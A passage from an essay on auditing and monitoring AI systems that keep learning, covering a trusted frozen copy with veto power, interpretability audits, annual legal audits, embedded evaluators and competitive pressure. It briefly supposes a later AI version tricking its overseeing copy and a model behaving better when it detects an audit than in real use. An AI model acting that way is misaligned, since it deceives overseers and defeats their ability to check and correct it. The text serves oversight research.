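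Byrnes also considers keeping a copy of the AGI from a time when people trusted it and letting the copy veto some of the later version's decisions. The copy would keep up with the AGI better than human reviewers could. But the later version might trick the copy, or the copy might hold back a later version that had changed for the better.

### Audits of today's models

Today's audits mostly suit models that stay fixed. Anthropic's researchers used text descriptions of activations in pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, partly to look for signs that a model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such signs more often in test conversations than in real use. A model that can tell tests from real use might behave better during an audit than afterwards, even if its weights never change.

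Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A system that keeps learning could change a lot between audits. At Cursor's fastest rate of one new version every five hours, a developer would release about 1,750 versions in that time. At the hypothetical rate of 1% per day, 97% of the features would have changed by the next audit.

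An annual audit could still be useful if it examined the developer's own monitoring. Auditors could check that the developer saved copies of the system, replaced stale probes and investigated alarms, and could repeat some of the developer's tests on a few of the saved copies. These checks cover the past year, so their results don't go out of date when the system learns something new, but they wouldn't show that the system is safe today.

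Evaluators who work inside a company can follow changes more closely. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four outside organisations, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If the six METR staff spent all their time reviewing features at one minute each, they would cover 2,880 a day, less than 3% of the 100,000 in the example. Embedded evaluators could do more good by choosing what to investigate and checking the company's automated tools.

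### Falling behind a careless competitor

A careful firm can keep its AGI running while it reviews a copy, which weakens Byrnes's point about competition. The firm would still have to pay for the analysis, and it would be relying on a system that had changed since it was last checked.

To avoid that risk, the firm could let the AGI learn in a separate copy and deploy each new version only after it passes review, much as Cursor does with Composer. The AGI in use would then be a series of frozen models, so the methods for frozen models would apply, but its learning would be delayed. Byrnes compares a person without continual learning to someone with complete anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories. If a review took an hour, written notes could probably cover the gap. If it took a month, an AGI doing research would have to work without the skills it had picked up since the last approved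 version, while a competitor's AGI that learned continually could keep building on its own.

A law requiring the same reviews of every developer would reduce the advantage of skipping them, at least among firms subject to it. Firms would accept such a law more readily if the reviews were shorter and cheaper, so faster automated interpretation would help here too. But the AI progress that speeds up the analysts' tools may also speed up the AGI's learning, and if both sped up equally, the analysts would be no closer to catching up.
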